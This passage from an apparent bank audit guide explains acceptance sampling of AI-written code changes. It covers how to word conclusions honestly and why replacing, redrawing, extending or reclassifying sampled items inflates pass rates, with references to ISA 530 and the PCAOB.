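At 95% confidence, at most four defective changes remain, or about 0.5% of the stratum. If the stratum had started with nine, reviewers with 80% sensitivity would have found four or fewer only 2% of the time. With eight, they would have done so 5.6% of the time, so the upper limit is eight, of which reviewers found four. This assumes that reviewers have the same 80% chance of catching each defective change, so it doesn't cover any kind of defect that they can't recognise.

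The head of operational risk, who doesn't manage the release, signs the decision:

| Decision entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Low risk | Passed. Released on October 12 |
| High risk | Full review complete, three defects repaired. Released on October 12 |
| Medium risk | Failed. Held on October 9, read in full by October 23, four defects repaired. Released on October 26 |
| Cause | Data dictionary out of date since January |
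| Wider search | All changes since January that used the dictionary, including those already live |
| Prevention | New dictionary in place before the tool writes another change. The next quarter counts as a new process |
| Confirmation | Internal audit checks the repairs and the search by November 30 |

The reason to search earlier releases is the cause of the missing loans, not the sample, which covers only one quarter. Two earlier versions of the report may have gone to the supervisor with loans missing, and if so, the bank has to correct them.

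### How to word the conclusion

"No defects found" describes what the reviewers saw, whereas "free of defects" is a claim about the whole batch that no sample can establish. Most bad wordings similarly generalize from the sample to the batch, and others omit a condition that the figure depends on.

| Incorrect | What is wrong | Better |
|---|---|---|
| "The low-risk changes are free of serious defects." | Dozens could still be defective | "Reviewers found no serious defects in 74 changes drawn at random from 1,500." |
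| "There is a 95% chance that the low-risk changes are fine." | The 95% describes the procedure, not this batch | "At 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of the 1,500 changes have a serious defect, assuming that reviewers recognise at least 80% of defective changes." |
| "The medium-risk defect rate is 0.5%, well within our 2% limit." | One in 186 ignores both chance and missed defects | "One of 186 sampled changes was defective. The rate could be as high as 3.2%, so the stratum failed." |
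| "We found four defects in 410 changes, a rate of 1%." | It mixes a full review of the riskiest changes with two samples | "We found three in all 150 high-risk changes, one in 186 medium-risk changes and none in 74 low-risk changes." |
| "Humans review our AI-written code." | They never read 1,426 of the changes | "Humans read every change that affects accounts or data access, and a random sample of the rest." |
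| "The tool's defect rate is below 5%." | The sample covers one stratum in one quarter | "The result applies to the low-risk changes in the October release." |

The 95% confidence in the second row holds only if sensitivity is at least 80%, a condition that someone could easily drop when shortening the report for the board. To allow for doubt about its seeded-defect estimate of sensitivity, the bank should claim 92.5% confidence instead.

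The fourth row errs on the side of caution by overstating the defect rate. Weighted to reflect the whole batch, the findings suggest that about 0.3% of the 2,400 changes were defective, not 1%. If the only defect had been among the 74 low-risk changes, the same mistake would have given a rate of 0.2% instead of about 0.8%, making the batch look better than it was.

### Replacing awkward items

A random sample can become worthless within a week of the draw. The most common cause is probably also the most innocent: the only person who understands a sampled change is on leave, so the team reviews the next one on the list instead.

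Suppose 60 of the 750 medium-risk changes concern an old payment system that few people understand, and 15 of those 60 are defective, while all the other changes are sound. The defect rate is then 2%, the rate the sample is meant to rule out. A random sample of 186, reviewed as drawn, would contain about 15 of the payment system changes, and the stratum would pass at most 5% of the time. If the team swaps each of those changes for an easy one from outside the payment system, the stratum passes every time.

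Under ISA 530, as published by IAASA, auditors may replace a sampled item only if the test doesn't apply to it, such as a properly voided check in a test of whether payments were approved. If the test applies but they can't carry it out, such as when someone has lost the documents, the item counts as a deviation. The PCAOB says auditors should ordinarily count such items as deviations too, and should ask why they couldn't be tested.

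A bank's equivalent of the voided check might be a change that engineers withdrew before the list was frozen but that stayed on it by mistake. The next item in the random order should replace it, and the report should include both. With an acceptance number of zero, a single change that nobody can judge fails the stratum, so the bank has good reason to contact the person on leave.

### Redrawing, or reading a few more

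After the bank had repaired the one medium-risk defect it found, someone might have suggested drawing a new sample. If four defective changes remained, a new sample of 186 would have contained none of them about 41% of the time. The file would then show a random sample of the right size with no defects and a correct calculation. A supervisor could detect the second draw only from the protocol, because the new sample's seed wouldn't match the lottery of October 3.

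Reading more items after finding a defect raises the chance that a bad stratum passes, though it seems more honest because the first defect still counts. Suppose the bank finds one defect and reads another 109 changes to reach 295, the sample size for the plan that allows one defect. A stratum with a 2% defect rate then passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. That increase is modest, and doing this once and reporting it would be defensible. It becomes a problem if the bank extends every failed sample until it passes. ISA 530 lists a larger sample among an auditor's options when the first gives no reasonable basis for a conclusion, but an auditor has other evidence to weigh and, unlike the bank, doesn't have to attach a confidence level. A team that expects to want a second look should choose a double or sequential plan at the start.

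### Changing the definitions afterwards

The bank could also have excused the missing loans in a meeting. Someone might argue that the defect is minor because the monthly report is only one of several, and may even be right. But if the bank can always find a reason to excuse a single defect, its acceptance number is in effect one, and its sample is too small for that. A stratum with a 2% defect rate then passes about 20% of the time.

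Calling the defect a one-off has the same effect. ISA 530 lets auditors treat a deviation as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after they have done extra work to become highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest. For AI-written code, a bank probably couldn't be that certain without reading most of the stratum, which the failure already required it to do.

Moving the change to another stratum is harder to spot. If the bank decides after the review that the overdue-loans report belongs in the high-risk class, the defect is counted among the changes that humans read in full, and the medium-risk sample shows no defects. The frozen list should therefore include each item's risk class. An item found to be in the wrong class keeps that class for the current batch, and the bank corrects the classification rule for the next batch.

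Raising the tolerable rate damages the figures less. The upper bound of 3.2% is correct whatever the limit, so the bank can honestly report it, but it can't claim that the stratum passed a 3.5% limit that nobody had mentioned before October.

If the review exposes a real gap in a definition and the bank applies corrected wording to the whole sample, the bank should report the results under both the old and new wording. If the stratum passes only under the new wording, the bank should treat it as failed and read the rest of the stratum.
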